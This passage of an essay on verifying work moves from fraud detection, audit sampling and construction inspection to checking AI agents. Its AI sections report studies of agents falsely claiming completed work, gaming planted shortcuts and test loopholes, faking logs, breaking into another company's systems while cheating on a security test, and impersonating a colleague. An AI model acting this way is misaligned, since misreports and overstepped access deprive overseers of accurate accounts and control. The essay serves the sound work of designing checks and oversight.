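ACFE's figures cover more ordinary cases. Tips led to the first detection in 43% of them, internal audit in 15%, management review in 13%, automatic transaction monitoring in 3% and external audit in 2%. Yet 83% of the victim organizations had external audits of their financial statements. Even if all the frauds that external auditors detected first were at these organizations, that is only about one in forty of the frauds there.

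The 43% for tips and 2% for external audits are shares of detected frauds, so they don't measure what share of all frauds each method finds. Suppose 1,000 frauds take place and only 100 are detected, 43 through tips and two through external audits. Tips have then found 4.3% of all frauds and external audits 0.2%. If 500 were detected in the same proportions, both rates would be five times as high, but the published percentages would be the same. ACFE also credits only the method that first detected a fraud, and an external auditor, who mostly works after the end of the year, will often arrive after someone else has noticed. ACFE's members chose which of their investigations to report, so the cases aren't a random sample of detected frauds either.

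An external audit is meant to give reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who read them. Half the frauds in ACFE's study cost $104,000 or less. For a company with $50 million in revenue, a $104,000 loss is about 0.2% of revenue, which an auditor could reasonably consider immaterial. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements. The typical fraud found by external auditors was more than twice as large as the typical one revealed by a tip, as you would expect if auditors concentrate on large amounts.

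So the 2% figure doesn't show that auditors do their own job badly. But auditors are seldom the first to find theft, so a clean audit opinion gives an owner little assurance that no one is stealing.

### Estimating how much fraud stays hidden

Nobody can list hidden frauds, and capture-recapture helps little when checkers all miss the same ones. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many there are by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms.

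Andersen audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting fraud became a scandal in late 2001. Andersen also audited about a fifth of large US public companies, and all of them suddenly needed a new auditor. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed, and so did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). Companies that Andersen hadn't audited got less of this scrutiny.

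The method needs two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If both are true, the share of former Andersen clients caught is the true rate of fraud, and the detection rate in normal times is

share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught.

Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003, so companies that started cheating later, or stopped because of the scandal, don't affect the result. One of their measures was restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts, excluding those that fixed simple clerical errors. Their totals imply that 117 of 2,404 other companies (4.9%) restated their accounts, compared with 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%).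 Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 34%.

The same calculation gives 29% for securities frauds that auditors helped to expose, but this is based on only 21 cases. The study's main estimate, which combines the two measures, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Two broader measures, based on shareholder lawsuits and on enforcement by the US securities regulator, gave 47% and 52%. Dyck and colleagues trust these less because they include misconduct that the extra scrutiny was less likely to reveal, such as a company's failure to disclose price fixing.

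The first assumption has some support, even though Andersen had approved Enron's accounts. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for misconduct that came out from 2004 to 2006, after most of the special attention had faded, and found no significant difference. This makes it less likely that Andersen's clients were in businesses where more fraud comes out.

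The second assumption is almost certainly false, so one third is best read as an upper estimate of the normal detection rate. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds among former Andersen clients, the normal rate would be 80% of 33%, or about 26%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came out. Dividing this by one third gives roughly 10% of companies committing securities fraud, detected or not, in any year, with a confidence interval from 7% to 14%.

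A bigger weakness here is that Dyck and colleagues could not establish intent, so some of what they call fraud is probably error. The companies settled the lawsuits before any verdict, and a restatement may correct an honest mistake. The one third also counts fraud caught by anyone, including regulators, journalists and employees as well as auditors. It is close to the 29% of major errors that a BMJ reviewer found, but that figure comes from one person reading one paper.

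### Seeing the raw records

In the Stapel and Wirecard cases, the reviewers and auditors had summaries or copies but not the underlying records. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal, compared what he could find with and without such records. He examined 526 trials submitted to the journal over about three years. He had spreadsheets of individual patient data for 153 of them and only the manuscripts for the other 373.

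Carlisle concluded that 67 (44%) of the trials with spreadsheets contained false data, but he identified only six (2%) among the trials without them. This makes sense because a convincing spreadsheet is harder to make up than a convincing average. In the spreadsheets, Carlisle found signs of fabrication such as blocks of values that someone had apparently copied from one group of patients to another.

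The two groups of trials were not comparable, though. The journal at first asked for spreadsheets when something seemed wrong, and later asked for them from all authors in certain countries. The trials with spreadsheets may therefore have been more likely to contain false data. But the difference would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If false data were only a quarter as common among the other trials, at 11%, Carlisle would still have caught only about one in seven of those cases from the manuscript. A second problem is that he judged the trials himself, and no court or university confirmed most of his conclusions.

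Raw records can also be fabricated. Stapel gave his co-authors complete data files that he had invented. Some authors will probably make better fakes as they learn which patterns editors look for, so the advantage that Carlisle measured may shrink.

### False reports by AI agents

An AI agent usually ends a long task with a report on what it did, and the person who assigned the task may read little else. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 such reports from real programming sessions against logs of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, and three or more in 13%.

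Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Many of these claims came with genuine work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated hadn't changed. Another filtered a tool's output to leave only the line that showed it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean". Someone who saw only the passing tests or the filtered line would have had little reason to doubt either report.

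The logs make these claims much easier to catch. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the log, and it found 87% of the false or unsupported claims. About 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. Access to the logs wasn't enough without a method for checking them, since the same AI model found only 60% when given the same logs and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

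Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether AI models falsely claim to have completed a review. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and recorded which files each model opened. A file counted as opened if the model saw even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the models left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete runs the model falsely claimed a complete review, in 27% it didn't mention the gap, and in only 20% did it disclose the gap.

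The researchers had planted defects in the files. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for models that had opened every file. Models that disclosed that their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but the user at least knew about the gap. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so rates in everyday use may be lower. Companies have also released newer versions of several of the models since then.

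An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted that its work was partial or had failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that a checker with limited time should focus on reports that claim success.

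Reward hacking is harder to measure. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, such as near-copies of the test examples in the training data. An agent could use these to score well without building a model that would work on new data. Kimi K2.5 took such shortcuts in 21% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 76%. Five of the seven agents took them more than half the time. Prompting the agents to care about valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

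*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found far lower rates, from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models in that test tried to change the rules of the task to succeed. *SpecBench* (2026), which looks for reward hacking in large programming tasks, found that weaker models tended to do it more. The *BAITBENCH* results don't fit that pattern well, since Opus 4.6 is not a weak model.

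These tests tempt agents to cheat in different ways and count different things, so averaging their rates would be meaningless. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, argues that such rates should stay separate. It recommends that anyone reporting a rate state whether the agent could see the tests or the scoring code, how the researchers decided what counted as cheating, and whether the cheating continued after they closed the loophole. A company can therefore assume that reward hacking happens, but it can't take the rate for its own work from any of these benchmarks.

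### Whether intent matters to the checker

Fraud requires intent, and it's unclear whether an AI agent can have any. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by checking only whether the agent reported work that its log shows it did not do. This is usually enough to decide whether to accept the work, because the wholesaler loses the same amount whether the contractor lied about the refunds or misunderstood them.

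An agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone can also produce defects that are as hard to find as fraud. Suppose an agent can run the wholesaler's fifty test invoices and keeps revising its program until all fifty come out right. Some of its changes will fix the program in general, and others will fix only the results for those fifty invoices. Any remaining errors are ones the test doesn't catch, so the test has lost much of its 92% chance of finding a bug.

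Training can have a similar effect over many more attempts. If the score depends on passing tests or writing a convincing report, training will favor whatever achieves that, including shortcuts the scorer doesn't detect. *EvalSafetyGap* provides some evidence for this, though only from one test of two related DeepSeek models. The model with additional reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores, exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the other. Smyth and colleagues consider a similar explanation for false claims of completion but didn't test it.

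So whether the work was shaped by the check is a better predictor of what the check will miss than the worker's state of mind. This makes it harder to apply detection rates from human code review or peer review to AI agents, because those rates mostly come from authors who didn't revise their work against the reviewer hundreds of times.

Intent matters more once the checker has found a problem. An honest error in one invoice gives little reason to doubt the next, unless both have the same cause, but evidence of fraud casts doubt on everything the worker has delivered. After the Testwell charges, the city had to arrange new tests across dozens of projects. Newsday's *Concrete testing company faces corruption charges* reported during the 2010 trial that 22 projects were safe and that officials were still waiting for results on at least 60 others. Because of the false reports, the city could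 not have known that the 22 were safe without testing the concrete again.

Reward hacking seems to warrant the same suspicion. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played series of games that contained a loophole. The models often needed several games to discover the loophole, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. If a checker finds one such shortcut in a long piece of agent work, it would be sensible to look for more before accepting the rest.

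Intent also matters because a deceiver may tamper with the evidence. Comparing an agent's report with its log works well if the log is accurate. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no long-term strategic deception, though the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. That is reassuring, but nobody knows how often monitoring catches deception that a model is trying to hide.

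AI agents have already interfered with the record of their work in one case. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. The agents expected the scorer to read their logs and tried ways of falsifying them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 logs, or roughly 7%. A company that relies on logs should therefore have a separate system record them somewhere the agent can't write to.

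## Samples and hold points: where and when to look

Someone still has to read the log, and a long run can have thousands of steps. A checker with a few hours has to choose which steps to look at, and when. Auditors mostly take samples. Building inspectors visit at fixed moments, before the next stage of work covers up the last one.

### How auditors use samples

Audit sampling means testing some of the items in an account to draw a conclusion about all of them. The US rules are in *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The rules let auditors accept some uncertainty because examining everything usually costs more than it is worth. A clean audit opinion therefore offers only reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

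The auditor first sets the tolerable misstatement, which is how much error an account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. The auditor then tests a sample and scales up the result. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements totaling $3,000 in those 50 items. The projected error is therefore 20 × $3,000, or $60,000. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the auditor couldn't accept the account as it stood. A projection of $48,000 wouldn't be very reassuring either, because a different sample could easily have given a higher figure.

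A sample can only reveal errors in the population it comes from. If the wholesaler checks fifty names on the contractor's list of refunds, it may find customers who aren't owed anything, but it won't find customers the contractor left off. To find those, it has to start from the invoices. Likewise, a sample of the steps in an AI agent's log won't show a step the agent skipped.

The auditor can also look at a faulty item and miss the fault. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, similarly says that programs that test every transaction remove sampling risk but can still test for the wrong thing.

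### The audit risk model

How much an auditor needs to test depends on how likely the accounts are to be wrong in the first place. Auditors express this with a formula called the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises, before anyone checks for it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks then fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Audit risk is the chance that all three happen, so the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong.

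Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5%. The accounts are complicated, so the auditor puts the inherent risk at 50%. The company has decent controls, which would miss an error 40% of the time. The chance that a material error reaches the auditor is then 50% × 40%, or 20%, and the auditor can miss up to a quarter of such errors, because 20% × 25% = 5%. If the company had no controls, the chance of an error reaching the auditor would be 50%, and the auditor could miss only one in ten.

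This is *p* × (1 − *d*), the formula for faulty work that gets through, with *p* split into inherent risk and control risk. The auditor's version is useful because it makes explicit that a worker's good record allows less testing.

The formula also gives a sensible rule for an unfamiliar worker. If the auditor sets both inherent and control risk at 100%, the auditor's own tests alone must bring the overall risk down to 5%. A company that has just started using an AI agent for its refunds is in roughly that position, and it shouldn't check the agent as lightly as a contractor it has used for ten years. The percentages are judgments, though. An auditor who is too optimistic about the company's controls will do too little testing and won't be able to tell that from the formula.

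### How many items to check

The calculation for the wholesaler's fifty invoices also works in reverse, to find the number of items needed. Let *p* now be the share of items that are faulty. One randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one faulty item, the checker needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

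*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up. At a fault rate of 5% this is 59 items, so the wholesaler's fifty were slightly too few. For low fault rates, *n* is close to 3 / *p*.

The formula assumes the checker notices every faulty item in the sample. If the checker notices only half, the chance of finding a fault in any one item falls from *p* to *p*/2, and the sample has to be about twice as large.

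| Share of items that are faulty | Sample if the checker notices every fault | Sample if the checker notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Population size hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A checker needs 299 items to test for a 1% fault rate whether there are 10,000 invoices or ten million, so sampling large volumes of repetitive work takes very little effort relative to the volume.

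The audit risk model determines the confidence level. An auditor who can accept missing a quarter of material errors would replace 0.05 with 0.25 and need 28 items to test for a 5% fault rate. The number rises to 45 if the detection risk is 10%, and to 59 if the auditor doesn't rely on the company at all.

The choice of items has to be unpredictable as well. If the wholesaler draws a fresh random sample after delivery, the worker can't have tuned the program to it. This takes more work than reusing the same fifty invoices, because somebody has to calculate the new invoices' correct totals, but it restores the 92% chance of catching a 5% error rate.

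### When one mistake is enough

Sampling works badly when a single mistake can ruin the whole job. Suppose an agent's run has 10,000 steps, and in one of them the agent overwrites the original invoices. A checker who reads 299 randomly chosen steps has about a 3% chance of reading that one. To have a 95% chance, the checker would have to read 9,500 steps. A sample of 299 is enough to test for a 1% fault rate, but that rate would mean 100 bad steps in this run, and there is only one.

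Auditors avoid this problem by examining such items individually instead of sampling them. The PCAOB tells them to do this whenever they can't justify the risk of leaving an item out, such as when an error in that item alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. If one customer accounts for a third of the wholesaler's sales, the wholesaler should check that customer's refund and sample the others.

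This requires knowing in advance which items matter. That is easy with invoices, because the amount is printed on them. It is harder with the steps of a long job, where a small decision in the first week can matter more than anything done later. Finding the step that caused the failure afterwards may not help much if the original invoices are gone.

### Hold points in construction

A reinforced concrete beam depends on the steel bars inside it. If the crew uses too few bars or puts them in the wrong place, the finished beam will look exactly like a good one. Scanning the beam or drilling into it is slow and gives less information than looking at the bare steel, so the hold point comes before the concrete is poured.

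With invented numbers, suppose the visit costs $500, moving misplaced bars costs $1,000, and repairing the beam after the pour costs $60,000. If 5% of beams have misplaced bars and the inspector notices 65% of these, the visit saves an average of 0.05 × 0.65 × $59,000, or about $1,900 per beam, before subtracting its $500 cost. It would still be worthwhile if only 1.5% of beams had the fault. If moving the bars cost the same before and after the pour, the inspector could just as well come at the end.

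Most US states and cities base their building rules on the International Building Code, which requires builders to leave work exposed until an inspector has approved it. For structural concrete and some other critical work, the code also requires the owner to hire qualified specialists to carry out special inspections. A special inspector can check the reinforcing steel in periodic visits, because it stays visible until the pour. But the inspector must be present continuously while workers place the concrete and take samples for strength tests, because nobody can see afterwards how they did it.

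A hold point can't cover everything. Laboratories commonly test the strength of concrete 28 days after the pour, and by then the crew may have built several more floors above it. The false Testwell reports were troublesome partly because the concrete was already in the buildings.

### Grenfell Tower and England's gateways

Grenfell Tower was an apartment block in London where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible cladding. The project needed approval from the local council's building control office, which checks plans and work against the building regulations.

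The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, concluded that this approval should have ensured that any errors in the design or materials were corrected before work started, but had not. Many of those involved in the refurbishment had made errors, at many points. Workload was part of the problem at the council. The inspector told the inquiry that he had been reviewing 130 projects at once, including complex ones of a kind he had no experience with, according to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell ‘reviewing 130 projects’*. That works out to about 18 minutes per project in a forty-hour week.

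The records were poor too. According to the law firm Beale & Co, the building control office claimed to have approved the plans on condition that the façade met official fire guidance. But nobody had put this condition in writing, and the council had destroyed surveyors' notes while clearing out old files. The builders did have to get approval, so there was formally a hold point, but it didn't involve much inspection.

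England responded with a stricter system for tall residential buildings and some others, generally those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. It has three approval points, called gateways. The first comes with the application for planning permission, when the planning authority gets specialist advice on fire safety (Building Safety Regulator, 2023). *Building control regime for higher-risk buildings (Gateways 2 and 3)*, a 2022 government factsheet, describes the other two. The builder has to show how the design will comply with the regulations before starting work (Gateway 2), and that the finished building complies before anyone may move in (Gateway 3).

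The evidence at the gateways is mostly plans and records, and Gateway 3 comes too late to see what is inside a wall. Between gateways, the regulator can therefore visit the site, temporarily forbid builders to cover up work, and cut into work they have already covered. Builders also need approval for major design changes, which matters because an approved plan gives little protection if someone later substitutes a cheaper material.

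These holds have caused delays. Complaints about the regulator's backlog were at their peak when the House of Lords committee began its inquiry in June 2025 (Parry, 2025, *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings*). According to HBD Online's *Lords call for changes to Building Safety Regulator approvals*, the committee proposed more approval stages, so that builders would settle the critical fire and structural features early and could start work while they finished designing less important parts. Work would then be held only for the parts where a mistake is dangerous.

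Approvals of new homes have since sped up, and by June 2026 they were outpacing new applications (Construction Enquirer, *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications*, 2026). But the approval system, which was created because of dangerous cladding, has also slowed the removal of that cladding. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reported in October that approvals were taking 33 weeks, while officials were monitoring 4,697 blocks that might need their cladding fixed.

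It is too early to tell whether the gateways make buildings safer. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* reports that the first new buildings are only now approaching the last gateway, and predicts that it will mainly be a test of record-keeping.

### How reliable the inspectors are

A hold point gives the inspector a chance to see a fault, but the inspector still has to notice it. The best evidence on this comes from a study of visual inspection that the US Federal Highway Administration published in 2001, in which 49 state bridge inspectors examined the same test bridges. In routine inspections, they rated the condition of each bridge's main parts, and each part received an average of four or five different ratings.

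Only 3.9% of the closer weld inspections correctly identified cracks. The study also asked 22 teams to estimate how much of a concrete deck had delaminated, or begun to separate into layers. Only six came within five percentage points of the researchers' figure. Thorough inspectors tended to find more, and inspectors who noticed small defects on one bridge were more likely to notice them on another.

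Inspectors did much better at finding cracks in a later study, but they still missed about a third of them. For *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) built a mock bridge at Purdue University with 70 known cracks in its painted steel parts. Thirty inspectors examined it up close from a lift and found an average of 46 cracks, or 65%. The best found 60 and the worst found 22.

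The inspectors also reported an average of 90 cracks that weren't there. This count includes places where an inspector noted only a possible crack, but someone would have had to examine those too. Inspectors who raised more false alarms didn't find more real cracks.

The Purdue inspectors knew they were looking for cracks, which may explain part of the difference from the 3.9% in the earlier study. Detection depended heavily on how close they could get. Eleven of them first tried from the ground, as in a routine inspection, and found 4% of the cracks, although some weren't visible from there. A one-inch crack had about a 50% chance of being detected, and a crack had to be five and a half inches long to reach 90%. Inspectors with more years in the job did no better, and if anything slightly worse.

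All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, the longest of which was three and a quarter inches. Some cracks, like some errors in scientific papers, are much harder to find than others, and sending more inspectors won't fix that.

Better equipment may not solve the problem either. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, inspectors used drones on the same specimens, and the results again varied widely between inspectors. Because neither training nor experience predicted performance well, Campbell and colleagues recommend requiring inspectors to pass a practical test. A company could also test whoever approves an AI agent's work by planting known errors and counting how many the approver finds.

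### Milestones and small code changes

Concrete physically hides the steel, but later work can also bury a mistake by building on it. If the wholesaler's contractor misunderstands the discount rules on day three and the wholesaler first looks on day thirty, the contractor has built 27 days of work on the mistake. Many contracts avoid this by dividing the job into milestones. The wholesaler might ask for the discount rules in writing and twenty finished refunds at the end of the first week, and let the contractor continue only after checking them. The same mistake would then affect only two days of work. Clients often tie payments to milestones, which gives the contractor a reason to stop and wait.

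Programmers get a similar benefit from small pull requests. If a developer submits one change a day, a reviewer can object before the next change depends on it, and the team can usually reverse a bad change without losing the others. A developer who works alone for six weeks and submits everything at once leaves the reviewer to choose between accepting a doubtful design and throwing away the work. But small changes can each look fine while the fault lies in how they fit together, so a project still needs some test of the whole.

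### Where agents' errors enter

Milestones help most if they come soon after the point where serious mistakes tend to happen. For AI agents, some recent evidence suggests that this point comes early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and traced each failure back to the earliest mistake that led to it. In the 88 runs where they compared the positions of the mistake and its visible result, the median mistake came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the two was 67% of the run. On a job of thirty working days, that would mean a mistake in the second week that didn't show in the output until about four weeks later.

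The most common mistakes were bad decisions despite adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as reporting a lookup the agent never did. In some runs the error came earlier, when a managing agent garbled the task it passed to the others, so they answered the wrong question.

In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run ended, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to several gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A reviewer who reads only the final report would miss this evidence.

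These numbers come from tracing done by an AI model, and Wang and colleagues haven't yet measured how well people would agree with it. When they compared its results with earlier human labels of the decisive mistake in each run, the two were within one step of each other 59% of the time, but the labels answer a slightly different question. Looking for the earliest mistake also pushes the result toward the start of the run by design. The study includes only failed runs, so early mistakes may be just as common in successful runs, where the agents fix them. Most of the runs had a few dozen steps or fewer, far less than six weeks of work. However, Wang and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error also typically came early and its symptoms much later.

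### When agents check their own work

AI agents do most of their checking at the end of a run. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify what agents were doing at each of 4,842 steps, in 193 runs on a set of computer tasks. Verification took up at most 14% of the agents' output. It was almost absent early in a run and peaked in the last part, so the agents were mostly checking whether they could stop.

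Runs with more verification succeeded more often, with 74% passing in the third with the most and 36% in the third with the least. This doesn't show that checking caused the difference, because an agent that gets stuck may never produce anything to verify. The study also combined several models and setups, and the better ones may verify more.

Shen and colleagues then built a system that checks the result of each subtask before other work relies on it, and it did better than the alternatives they tested. The system also changed how agents divide the work and share information, so we can't credit the improvement to the checks alone. But an early check would probably help if mistakes enter in the first fifth of a run and the agent doesn't look for them until the last fifth.

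### Where to stop an agent

An AI agent is easier to inspect than a construction crew in one respect. If a separate system records every step, a reviewer can still see most of the work a month later. But the log may not preserve everything the agent relied on, such as a web page that has since changed. An agent can also do things that nobody can reverse, like sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file.

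Restoring an agent from a saved copy often doesn't help. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. Restoring can also do harm, because the agent may repeat an action it has already completed, such as a payment.

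Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which an agent had to use a simulated company's chat system to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different person, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent itself.

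A reviewer who read ten of the 98 actions at random would have had about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of those two. A rule that held every change to a user account for approval would have stopped the renaming every time, provided the approver noticed the problem. This applies the auditor's rule of examining certain items individually, but before the action instead of afterwards.

It would make sense for the wholesaler to stop the agent at two points. The first is early, once the agent has written down its understanding of the discount rules and calculated a few refunds, because a mistake there would affect everything that follows. The second is just before it pays anyone or changes the original invoices. In between, the agent can work without interruption, and the wholesaler can check a random sample of the ordinary refunds before the payments go out.

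Adding more stops doesn't necessarily make the work safer. A person who has to approve all 98 actions will soon be overloaded, like the Grenfell inspector with 130 projects, and will probably approve the renaming along with everything else.

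## Length and volume: whether longer tasks are harder to check

A longer task isn't always harder to check. As a task grows, three things tend to increase, and they cause different problems: the number of places where something can go wrong, the distance between an error and its first visible effect, and the amount a checker has to read.

### What grows with a task

Suppose an agent makes a slip in 0.1% of its steps and never corrects one. The chance of at least one slip in 1,000 steps is

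1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The chance of at least one slip is about 10% over 100 steps, and a slip is practically certain over 10,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents fix some of their slips and one slip often leads to others.

A reviewer who finds 60% of slips lowers the chance that at least one remains after 1,000 steps from 63% to 33%. After 10,000 steps, the same reviewer leaves at least one slip 98% of the time, and would have to find 96% of slips to get back to 33%. So a detection rate that is good enough for a short job can be almost useless for a long one if a single slip can ruin it. If the wholesaler can tolerate a few wrong refunds, length matters much less, because a random sample of the same size is still enough.

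Even in a small piece of work, an error may not show its effect until much later. A fault in a twenty-line backup program, for example, may not show until a disk fails two years later. A translation of a long novel has thousands of places for an error and takes days to read, but a mistranslated sentence on page 3 can be seen there and rarely affects later pages. Agents' work often resembles the backup program, since the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced typically went wrong early and showed it much later, a delay that hold points shorten.

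The effort needed to check work depends largely on how much there is to read, which can grow without the task becoming any harder. If an agent writes 5,000 lines where 500 would do, the reviewer has ten times as much to read. People seldom overwhelm their reviewers this way, because they usually take longer to write something than a reviewer takes to read it.

### Why checking might get harder

Checking an answer can be harder than finding one. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), gives the example of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks the common intuition that checking is easier comes from a special class of problems called NP, which are, roughly, problems whose solutions are quick to check. A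 password, for example, takes a second to test and perhaps years to guess.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a client doesn't need such a method. If a contractor delivers a program the client can't understand, the client can send it back and ask for one that is obviously right. This is a good answer as long as the client can tell work that is obviously right from work that only looks right.

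Wentworth's more practical argument is about properties that a buyer doesn't think to check. A desk and chair that hold your neck at a slightly bad angle may feel fine in the shop. When your neck hurts months later, you may never connect the two, so the manufacturer has little reason to fix the problem. The wholesaler will check some refund totals, but may not check whether anyone but the contractor could update the program when the discount rules change. Longer jobs probably contain more decisions like this, because nobody can fully specify six weeks of work. But these examples show that some important properties are hard to check, not that most are, and it is still far easier to find out whether a chair is comfortable than to build one.

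Catalini, Hui and Wu's 2026 paper on artificial general intelligence, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing costs. In its model, automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way. The range of tasks that agents can do therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. Tasks that are cheap to automate are safe to hand over if they are also affordable to check, while those that are too expensive to check are in the model's "Runaway Risk Zone".

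Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can judge in seconds. They also expect checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to check work by doing routine work, and companies are automating those junior jobs. A company that uses unchecked output keeps the savings, while other people bear part of the harm when it goes wrong.

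If a check prevents the same losses as before, it is still worth as much when production gets cheaper. Suppose agents cut the cost of the refund job from $5,000 to $50, while two days of checking still cost $1,600. Checking goes from about a quarter of the total cost to 97%, and a manager will be tempted to skip it. The bigger problem is volume, because at $50 a job the wholesaler will order many more jobs and may not have enough engineers to check them.

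The model also depends on people continuing to do most of the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence because the two share blind spots. The evidence on AI reviewers partly supports this, since their criticisms overlap much more than human reviewers' do. But in some tests the best AI reviewers find most of the known bugs, so the cost of at least some checking is falling too.

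### Why it might not

Christiano accepts that some properties are very hard to check, such as whether a program is secure, because someone can hide a flaw in one spot while the checker has to examine everything. But a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. A client could therefore have one AI system do the work and a second look for flaws, and would only need to judge the flaws the second system reported.

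*The verification asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD, which an Anthropic model found in April 2026. One example proves that a bug exists, but no number of examples can prove that all the bugs are gone. This difference matters more as the work gets longer. Confirming one reported flaw takes about as long in a large program as in a small one, at least if the flaw is all in one place, but showing that no flaws remain takes longer the more code there is.

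A search that finds nothing is still evidence. Suppose the client thinks there is a 50% chance that a program has a serious flaw, and the search would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

A program ten times as long would probably have a higher starting chance of a problem and get a less thorough search, so the same result would be less reassuring. The client also has to deal with false reports. Christiano notes that although a correct report is easy to confirm, showing that a plausible one is wrong can take hours.

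Machine-checked proofs are the clearest examples of long work with a short check. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker checks every step and flags any error at the step where it occurs. However long the proof is, a mathematician who wants to rely on the result only has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

Programmers can use the same technique on software, but somebody has to state formally what the program should do, and that statement can be wrong. Suppose a client wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The client should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot here but might not be in a fifty-page specification. A proof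 that the wholesaler's program follows the written discount rules is no help if a salesperson promised some customers a different discount by phone.

AI can also write the formal description, but *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that such a description can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about, much as working code can be hard to maintain.

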